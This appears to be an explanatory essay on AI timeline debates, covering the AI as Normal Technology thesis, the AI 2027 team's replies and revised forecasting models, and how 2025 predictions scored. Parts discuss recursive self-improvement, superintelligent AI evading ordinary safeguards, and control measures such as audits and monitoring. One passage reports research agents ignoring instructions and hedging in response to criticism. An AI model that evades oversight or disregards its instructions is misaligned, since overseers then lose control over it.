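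"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that greater intelligence cannot help much with some tasks. For example, nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. The paper makes the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

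Their safety proposals follow from this. If AI does harm only when someone deploys it, then audits, monitoring and limits on its access can prevent much of the harm even if nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend. For misuse, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, gives the example of computer worms. Defenders coped through better software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biological weapons, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

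Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most measures that stop companies from releasing powerful models. They argue that such measures restrict people who have done no harm, and would delay access to similar capabilities by only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. This argument does not depend on slow diffusion, and they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing damage. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their view of the labour market but thought that AI's dangers could justify extraordinary regulation. Those two positions are consistent, because the argument about the labour market has little in common with the argument about regulation.

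The thesis has only indirect implications for AGI timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in methods could be "arbitrarily sped up", and they attached no probabilities to dates. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. A forecaster could accept their account of the economy and still expect an AI to pass Metaculus's four tests in 2028, but could not easily expect AI to do nearly every job as well as the best people soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can't build such an AI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn much of what it needs from real workplaces.

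### Attention after GPT-5

The essay had readers before GPT-5. In June 2025, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* contrasted it with *AI 2027*. Press coverage grew in August and September. On 9 September, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the thesis in their newsletter, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology, and reported "a surge of interest" since GPT-5's launch. In the previous month, the New York Times had run three opinion pieces discussing the essay in depth, by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, David Wallace-Wells, and Ezra Klein. The Economist had published an article on the thesis the week before the guide. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no readership figures and only surmised that disappointment with GPT-5 was part of the cause of the surge.

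People in business and policy also took up the idea. Narayanan presented it at a World Bank conference. Managers in charge of AI strategy in several industries told him and Kapoor that they had already been thinking along these lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The technology publisher O'Reilly endorsed the essay, and a reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell thought its title might become as useful a slogan as "Code is Law". A critic on LessWrong, in *AI is not normal technology*, attributed the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and admitted to wanting that too.

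Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who had adopted their view because of GPT-5 had probably misunderstood that view. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology keeps improving rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their thesis. They counted GPT-5 as a success of the kind they expected, because a change to the product brought an existing capability to many more people. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason, which greatly increased that share.

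Gary Marcus offered disappointed readers a better explanation of GPT-5. He thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to AGI because they mostly reproduce patterns from their training data, so they fail unpredictably on unfamiliar problems, and making them larger will not fix this. In his view, AGI will also need explicit rules, symbols and a model of how the world works. This is a claim about what the technology can do, so the abilities of each new model are evidence for or against it. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 are a serious problem for the claim that language models can't handle anything new, although Marcus could fairly reply that the software that checks such proofs is symbolic.

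Both positions can be called sceptical, but they also lead to different dates. In 2025 Marcus was willing to settle on 8 to 15 years for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Marcus allows for AGI much sooner even though he doubts the technology more than they do.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Scott Alexander answered the essay on behalf of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis tools, doctors began asking ChatGPT. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second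 opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures differ so much partly because "clinical decisions" include far more than diagnosis. Neither figure shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of AI.

More importantly, Alexander argued that the *AI 2027* scenario requires only three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are skilled users and face little regulation, so they could automate their own research while hospitals and law firms were still deciding which AI tools to buy. Evidence of slow adoption elsewhere does not rebut this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also left military AI out of their analysis.

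He then questioned the speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. He argued that self-driving cars needed two decades because current AI learns poorly from few examples, and that nobody has shown this can't improve. A reader objected that teenagers may start with brain circuits that evolved for balance and movement, so their hours of practice may understate how much learning driving requires. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the related possibility that an AI which became extremely good at laboratory tasks would pick up general skills and need little feedback in new fields. That would require training on one kind of task to improve performance on others, which happened less with the reasoning models of 2025 than people had hoped.

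Alexander also saw no reason why human ability should be the limit in forecasting or persuasion. He argued that in many fields, someone more talented or with better tools had broken records that seemed to mark the limit of human talent. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point, which was to compare AI working alone with trained people who can use simple tools. They do not think biology fixes how well people forecast, and they expect people with AI to keep improving.

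He agreed that audits and monitoring would help keep AI safe while it was about as capable as people. But he thought a superintelligent AI would be more like a determined intelligence agency, which precautions against ordinary criminals would not stop. He also objected to dismissing risks because they are speculative. In early March 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions, and by the time the evidence was conclusive it was too late to prepare.

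All this rests on a disagreement about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Alexander and his colleagues expect it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to overcome the other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in the essay, because they think a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. Narayanan later gave the example of medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. This is a good reply to people who expect AI to cure cancer within months of becoming superintelligent, but a weak one to people forecasting AGI, because an AI company could have AI far more capable than its own researchers long before any trial had finished. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

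### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team. This led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published on 12 November.

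They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper. They all agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI was near. Industries would hand over tasks to AI gradually, and the people who had done those tasks would mostly find other tasks. They also agreed that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

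Neither camp thought strong AGI was likely before 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. *AI 2027* treated the benchmarks as stronger evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research. Both camps wanted outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also wanted governments to watch for any company that was rapidly improving its AI in secret.

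The article is less helpful on what would change anyone's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan had named a nearer-term test in a debate with Ajeya Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion. The *AI 2027* team named no such near-term test. They thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years, so a decade without it would count against them, but an AI that still failed at booking flights in 2029 would not. When a reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would move each side most, the authors said only that they were still working on measures that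 could tell the two futures apart.

Both camps agreed on some predictions that were too cautious, including that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of a new algorithm for one of the central problems in computer science. Mathematics and computer science are unusual because a computer can check the results, but few people would exclude them from science for that reason.

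### Adoption and output in 2026

The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) reported in April that even Sam Altman, who had every reason to want faster adoption, said it felt "surprisingly slow" considering what AI could do. The number of AI users is no longer the obstacle. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that ChatGPT apparently grew from 100 million users to only 200 million in the year after its first rush. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion by September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that an early rush proves little, but if they expected the slower growth to continue, they were wrong.

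Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so software is the best place to test the thesis. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Newport surveyed more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software engineering as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for it. AI speeds up the middle layer, which Narayanan estimated in his keynote had been only about a third of the work. By the formula in the previous section, making that third ten times as fast makes the whole job 1.4 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

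Two studies of programmers' output give this some support. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and coding was a third of the job, the formula would give a gain of 27%. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, but partly by luck, since coding activity is not the same as coding speed and 180% is the top of a range. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The extra code was therefore not obviously worse, so poor quality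 alone is a less likely explanation for the small rise in releases in the first study.

Both results are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they do not show that the outer layers of the sandwich will stay hard to automate as AI improves. Agents have only recently become good enough at coding for anyone to test them on deciding what to build. Companies may also need a year or two to turn more code into more products. If so, the gap between activity and releases would shrink even without further progress in AI.

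Employment figures are even less useful for choosing between the two camps. Thompson accepted in May that American growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI were still growing. The programmer Willison (2026) cited New York's layoff notices, which have included a question about AI since March 2025, to support his view that AI was not causing mass unemployment. But the *AI 2027* team had agreed that AI would look normal until shortly before strong AGI, so both camps expected much the same figures.

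Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always get the same 70% of tasks right, or it might fail at random on any of them. A company can safely give the first kind of agent the tasks it always gets right. The second kind, given one task a day, has only a 17% chance of getting through a five-day week without a mistake. In the keynote, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that for now AI would mostly assist workers and seldom replace them. But an average over many tasks can hide jobs that AI already does reliably, and companies will automate those first.

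Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting has come closer to failing. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August. The people led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction. If trained teams are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should now stop improving at about their level. If it pulls well ahead on geopolitical questions, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about one of the few tasks on which they made a definite prediction.

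Kapoor and Narayanan have also grown more willing to discuss a discontinuity. In 2025 they rejected a fast takeoff and thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, since the prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted "mounting evidence" that agents could work alone for very long periods on some tasks. In July, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He argued that even if a company achieved it within a year, it would not put everyone out of work, because it would not by itself produce humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence.

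He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great flashes of scientific insight that connect seemingly unrelated ideas. He said this before the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The community behind the Lean proof checker certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result fits his broader argument that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, because a computer can check a proof. But it makes creativity a poor choice as his main example of what such AI lacks.

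In August, he and Kapoor published their most direct evidence on whether AI can do research that can't be checked automatically. Their AI as Normal Technology post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes an experiment in which they and their colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars to spend and six days to work. The researchers who had written those papers judged the results and rejected both. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the paper behind the post, reports that the agents did all of the engineering without help but lacked judgment. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, answered criticism by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

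Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges, who knew that AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged both problems, as well as their own stake in the result. Failures such as unspent budgets and ignored instructions also look like problems that companies could fix fairly quickly through training. In November, METR's staff reported that models had improved at similar open-ended work within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If agents begin to pass it, AI companies will have little reason to expect their own research to stay normal, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

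## November 2025 to January 2026: the AI 2027 authors publish later dates

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo replied to a post on X about one of OpenAI's coding models, writing that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". According to the AI Futures Project's record of its forecasts, he added that his date was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His forecast had barely moved since August, when he had put AGI at the end of 2029, but many people took the post as an admission that the scenario had failed.

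### The argument over the title

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus presented the post as breaking news and said he had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt misled. Other critics wanted the group to rename or retract the scenario.

In *AI #144*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the demand for a retraction absurd. He recalled that at publication the team had given powerful AI by 2027 a roughly 30% chance, and Kokotajlo had given it about 40%. Lowering such an estimate later does not show that the scenario was a mistake. Mowshowitz thought the group should display its current median prominently on the page, but he argued that changing the title or the story's dates after every revision would only confuse readers.

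He was right about the retraction, but the title is harder to defend because many people who have heard of *AI 2027* remember little except the year. Kokotajlo disliked the idea of renaming it but conceded that the group might have to. He said the group was also working on a scenario called "AI 2032", built around Eli Lifland's median, so that 2027 would not be the only date people saw. He has since written that "What Superintelligence Looks Like", another title he had considered, would have been better.

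A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter had a different complaint, that the date slipped every time the team discussed its forecasts, from 2027 to 2028, 2029 and then 2030. This gave the reader little confidence that the team could predict anything. The move from 2027 to 2028 came before publication. But the complaint had some basis, because most of the errors that people found in the April model had made its dates too early.

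### From computing power to an Automated Coder

At the end of December, the AI Futures Project replaced that model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single simulation that runs from present-day AI to superintelligence. Anyone can change its settings on a website.

It measures AI's ability by effective compute, the computing power a company would need to train an equally good model with today's methods. If *C* is the computing power a company really uses for training and *S* is the efficiency of its software compared with today's, then

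$$E = C \times S$$

A company can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding methods that need half as many. The group estimates that GPT-5 represents about 10,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-4.

The group then estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. It relates effective compute to METR's 80% time horizon and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers. The forecaster has to choose that length. Lifland chose 125 years of work, while Kokotajlo was unsure whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. A reader suggested a shorter requirement, because METR tests models with fairly basic tools and better tools would let them handle longer projects. The group replied that a small reduction would be reasonable.

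The forecaster also has to decide whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much progress as the one before, or less, as on the April model's superexponential curve. A simplified calculation shows how these two choices interact. It starts from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that effective compute grows at a steady rate.

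| Each doubling compared with the last | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same | mid-2028 | end of 2031 |
| 5% easier | December 2027 | October 2029 |
| 10% easier | August 2027 | mid-2028 |

The choice between one month and 125 years moves the date by three and a half years if all doublings are equally hard, but by only 11 months if each is 10% easier than the last.

In the full model, the growth rate of effective compute changes over time. Computing power grows more slowly in later years as companies run into limits on chips, energy and money, but AI's help with research speeds up the growth of effective compute. The dates for an Automated Coder vary even more than in the simplified version.

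| Settings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, each doubling easier than the last | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's, all doublings equally hard | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's, equally hard but starting from the recent four-month rate | 2030 |
| Lifland's, each doubling easier than the last | 2031 |
| Lifland's, all doublings equally hard | 2042 |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity, noting that the difficulty setting alone can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the right setting, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers should give a narrower range. Kokotajlo had already written in December that he would rather extrapolate such speedups "if only we had the data". His group later added that method, as *Q2.5 2026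 Timelines Update* (2026) explains.

### Can a time horizon be infinite?

Both authors preferred settings that eventually make the horizon infinite. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a physicist objected that an infinite horizon makes no sense for a finite machine. Chess programs are far better than any person, but they can't solve infinitely long puzzles. An AI would be superhuman if it could reliably do a job that takes a person ten years, which is about as much actual programming as one engineer does in a career. The horizon could pass that point and keep growing exponentially.

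Kokotajlo replied with a simple picture. Suppose that a person who spends time *t* on a problem reaches a performance of *h*₀ + *ht*, and an AI reaches *a*₀ + *at*. The AI starts ahead, so *a*₀ is larger than *h*₀, but it gains less from extra time, so *a* is smaller than *h*. The person catches up after a time

$$H = \frac{a_0-h_0}{h-a}$$

which is the AI's time horizon. As AI gets better at using extra time, the denominator shrinks, and when it reaches zero people never catch up. An infinite horizon in this sense means only that there is no length of task at which a person does better, which answers the objection about finite machines.

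It doesn't show that the horizon will grow faster than exponentially before then. If the gap between *h* and *a* halves every few months, the horizon doubles every few months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth is faster than exponential only if AI is on course to close the gap completely. The physicist also doubted the straight lines, because AI performance usually rises with the logarithm of the effort and then levels off. Another reader mentioned Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Engineers have used better computers to design better chips for decades, but the growth stayed exponential.

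### From coding to research judgement and takeoff

Until AI can do all of a company's coding, the part it can't do limits the company's progress. Suppose AI does half of the coding tasks at almost no cost and the programmers all move to the other half. With the model's default settings, this gives the company 2.8 times as much coding labour. Extra workers in parallel are less useful than faster ones, so the model takes the square root of 2.8, which is equivalent to the programmers working 1.7 times as fast.

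Faster coding lets researchers set up more experiments, but experiments also need chips. The group was very unsure how much this constraint matters. Its 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201 times. Greenblatt's estimate of the gain from faster engineers implies a limit of just under 2 times.

The group calls the other skill that research needs "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. In the model, a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. Once it matches the best researchers, it counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher.

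This is one of the least certain parts of the model. If the human pattern continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much from each experiment. The model has limits that lower such figures, but no researcher that far above the median has ever existed, and the group's survey on differences in taste had only 12 responses.

Research effort *R* is the number of experiments, suitably weighted, multiplied by taste. It improves software according to

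$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta}R$$

where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste, and so raises *R* again.

Whether takeoff is fast depends largely on whether taste improves quickly enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Suppose taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute. If computing power and coding stay fixed after research is fully automated, each doubling in the speed of research takes

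$$b = 2^{\beta/m-1}$$

times as long as the one before. Lifland's median settings give a *β* of 0.315 and an *m* of 0.248, so *b* is about 1.2 and progress from taste alone slows down. In the April model *b* was about 0.7. Ten doublings would take about 26 times as long as the first one with the new figure, but only about three times as long with the old one.

More chips and better coding still help, so the new model does not imply that takeoff would stop. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, taste alone is enough to make each doubling come faster than the last, and in 17%, progress accelerates at least as strongly as it did in the April model. Early arrivals also tend to come with fast takeoffs, because some settings speed up research both before and after full coding automation. Kokotajlo was unsure about that link, because if AGI came late, companies would have far more computing power by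 then and takeoff might be extremely fast.

### Why full coding automation moved three to five years

The AI Futures Project compared the two models using Lifland's median settings and the old milestone, the Superhuman Coder. The April model's time-horizon method gave January 2027 if doublings get easier and September 2028 if they don't. The new model gave December 2031, almost five years later than the first date and a little over three years later than the second. The group broke down the five-year difference, and the table sorts its figures by the kind of change.

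| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the Superhuman Coder | about 2 years | Modelling |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year | Modelling |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | about 1 year | New projection |
| Slower growth than expected in the 80% time horizon | 0.6 years | New evidence |
| Other settings, mostly about the time horizon | about 0.4 years | Mostly judgement |

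The largest item has two causes. One is that the April model left out part of the effect of diminishing returns. The group had not realised that the model implied software would improve twice as fast forever if AI permanently doubled the speed of research. With a *β* of 0.315, the rate of improvement doubles at first but returns to its old level once software efficiency has risen ninefold, unless research effort keeps increasing.

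The April model also overestimated the speedup from AI in the years before full coding automation. Early speedups compound, because each one brings forward everything after it, including the next speedup. About half of this error came from the bug that Lifland had fixed in the summer. The other half came from a modeling choice about how the speedup grows between the present and the Superhuman Coder. The new model instead calculates that growth from the share of coding that AI can do.

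So at least three of the five years come from building the model differently, and only about seven months come from measurements of AI. Even seven months may be too many, because the group counted only the 80% horizon, on which progress had been disappointing, and left out a good result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. The projection of slower growth in chips and staff is partly a response to industry news, but it is not evidence that AI had stopped improving.

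The five-year figure is also measured from the April model as first published. By the summer, corrections had moved Lifland's time-horizon median more than two years later, so nearly half of the change came before GPT-5's release. The December update added less than three years to the corrected forecast.

### The medians in January 2026

In January 2026 the group published its members' AGI forecasts going back to 2018. Here AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the new model defines more concretely as AI that could take over 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation. A dash means the record has no new figure.

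| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
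| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early figures are rough. Kokotajlo's first two are guesses based on the 30% and 40% chances he had given for human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", not for AGI. Still, his median in January 2026 was about where it had been five years earlier. Lifland's median fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then rose by about four years by January 2026. The gap between their medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to four years in 2026.

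Kokotajlo and Lifland gave different reasons for their 2025 revisions. FutureSearch quotes Kokotajlo's August explanation as "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". Lifland attributed his July change to the corrections and to METR's trial with experienced developers, which was the only evidence about AI among his reasons. He attributed his November change to early results from the new forecasting model.

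Both of them combined the model's output with their own judgment. Lifland's simulations had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved this to mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He mainly wanted to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same allowance in April and was glad he had. He also thought that a shortage of training data might slow progress in ways the model did not include.

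For AGI he adjusted in the other direction, from about mid-2036 to the start of 2035, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and its effect on the wider economy, both of which could speed up takeoff. He also raised his estimate of the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. His medians for the Automated Coder and AGI are therefore two and a half years apart, less than half the model's gap.

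Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened his distribution. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Intuitively, he felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away and that events would follow *AI 2027* a year or two late. He mostly deferred to the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. As a rough check, he extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and roughly quadrupling annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

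He also had private information that pointed to shorter timelines, and he expected to move his date somewhat earlier within a few months. A forecast should already include any change the forecaster expects to make, so his published median was probably a little later than his evidence justified.

Kokotajlo said he would shorten his timeline if the time horizon kept growing at its recent rate or if AI revenue quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled or grew less than that. He thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow within a year or two, because companies would not be able to keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's results had shown no such slowdown by November 2026.

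### What the newspapers compared

Several newspapers reported the new model as a large retreat by Kokotajlo. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which first ran in the Guardian, reported that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project lists the Washington Post's headline as "The world has a few more years".

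The group objected to three things in this coverage. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median-based date in the new one. The most likely year in a timeline usually comes before the median, so that comparison would show a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. Several also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, though the site showed Lifland's settings by default and said so in its introduction.

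The Irish Examiner's article was more careful than this list suggests, since it called 2027 a "most likely" guess and mentioned that some of the team had longer timelines. But it still compared that guess with a later date of a different kind. The 2034 date for superintelligence presumably came from the website's default run, which uses the median value of every setting. That run's result can differ from the median of thousands of simulations, and here it put superintelligence a year before Lifland expected AGI.

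The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and wrote to each outlet. It said that only one replied, and that this outlet denied that anything in its article was wrong.

A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic. The next table follows the group's convention that a year on its own means the middle of that year.

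| Comparison | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers: old mode against new run, for automated coding | 2027 | early 2030s | 3 to 6 years |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | mid-2028 | December 2030 | about 2 years 5 months |
| Lifland's AGI median | mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Lifland's median for automated coding | mid-2030 | mid-2032 | 2 years |

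In the last row, the April date is for the Superhuman Coder and the later one is for the Automated Coder, which does not have to be nearly as fast or as cheap to run. If both dates were for the same milestone, Lifland's forecast would have moved by somewhat more than two years. His AGI date moved further than his coding date because he now expected two and a half years between the coding milestone and AGI, up from one in April.

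Kokotajlo's forecast therefore moved about half as far as "2027" and "early 2030s" suggest. The change was still large for such a short-range forecast. In April 2025 he expected AGI in a little over three years, and nine months later he expected it in almost five.

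## How the forecasts for 2025 scored

Kokotajlo moved his forecast in August 2025 partly because progress had been slightly slower than he expected. People remember their old expectations poorly, and Greenblatt had to reconstruct some of his own, so the fairest test uses predictions recorded in advance. By that test, AI advanced in 2025 about as fast as people with short timelines had predicted. Progress was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, but faster than most experts and superforecasters had predicted.

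### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best AI benchmark scores and several other figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part, and that half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Nearly three-quarters had worked on AI or studied it, mostly for five years or less. If 2025 had been a disappointing year for AI, their forecasts would probably have been far too optimistic.

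| | When the survey ran | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
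| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters overestimated the score on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that companies train their models specifically to do well on it. Their forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores that might bring more scrutiny. A few of these results are hard to compare over time, because OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems.

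The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The small overestimate after o3 is consistent with Greenblatt having taken seriously the possibility of an eight-hour time horizon by August. It also gives some support to the people who felt let down in 2025.

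Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct one, about $6.4 billion, tripling would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on each benchmark, but only 58% did on revenue.

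They also had mixed results on risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training in biology.

These results are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, AI is on track for the forecasters' median AGI date of 2030, because their benchmark forecasts were about right. But Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do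 at work.

The survey gives some evidence that the best-known forecasters can predict AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford 14th. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, although Kokotajlo had answered before the o3 announcement. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how each question resolved.

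### How AI 2027 compared with 2025

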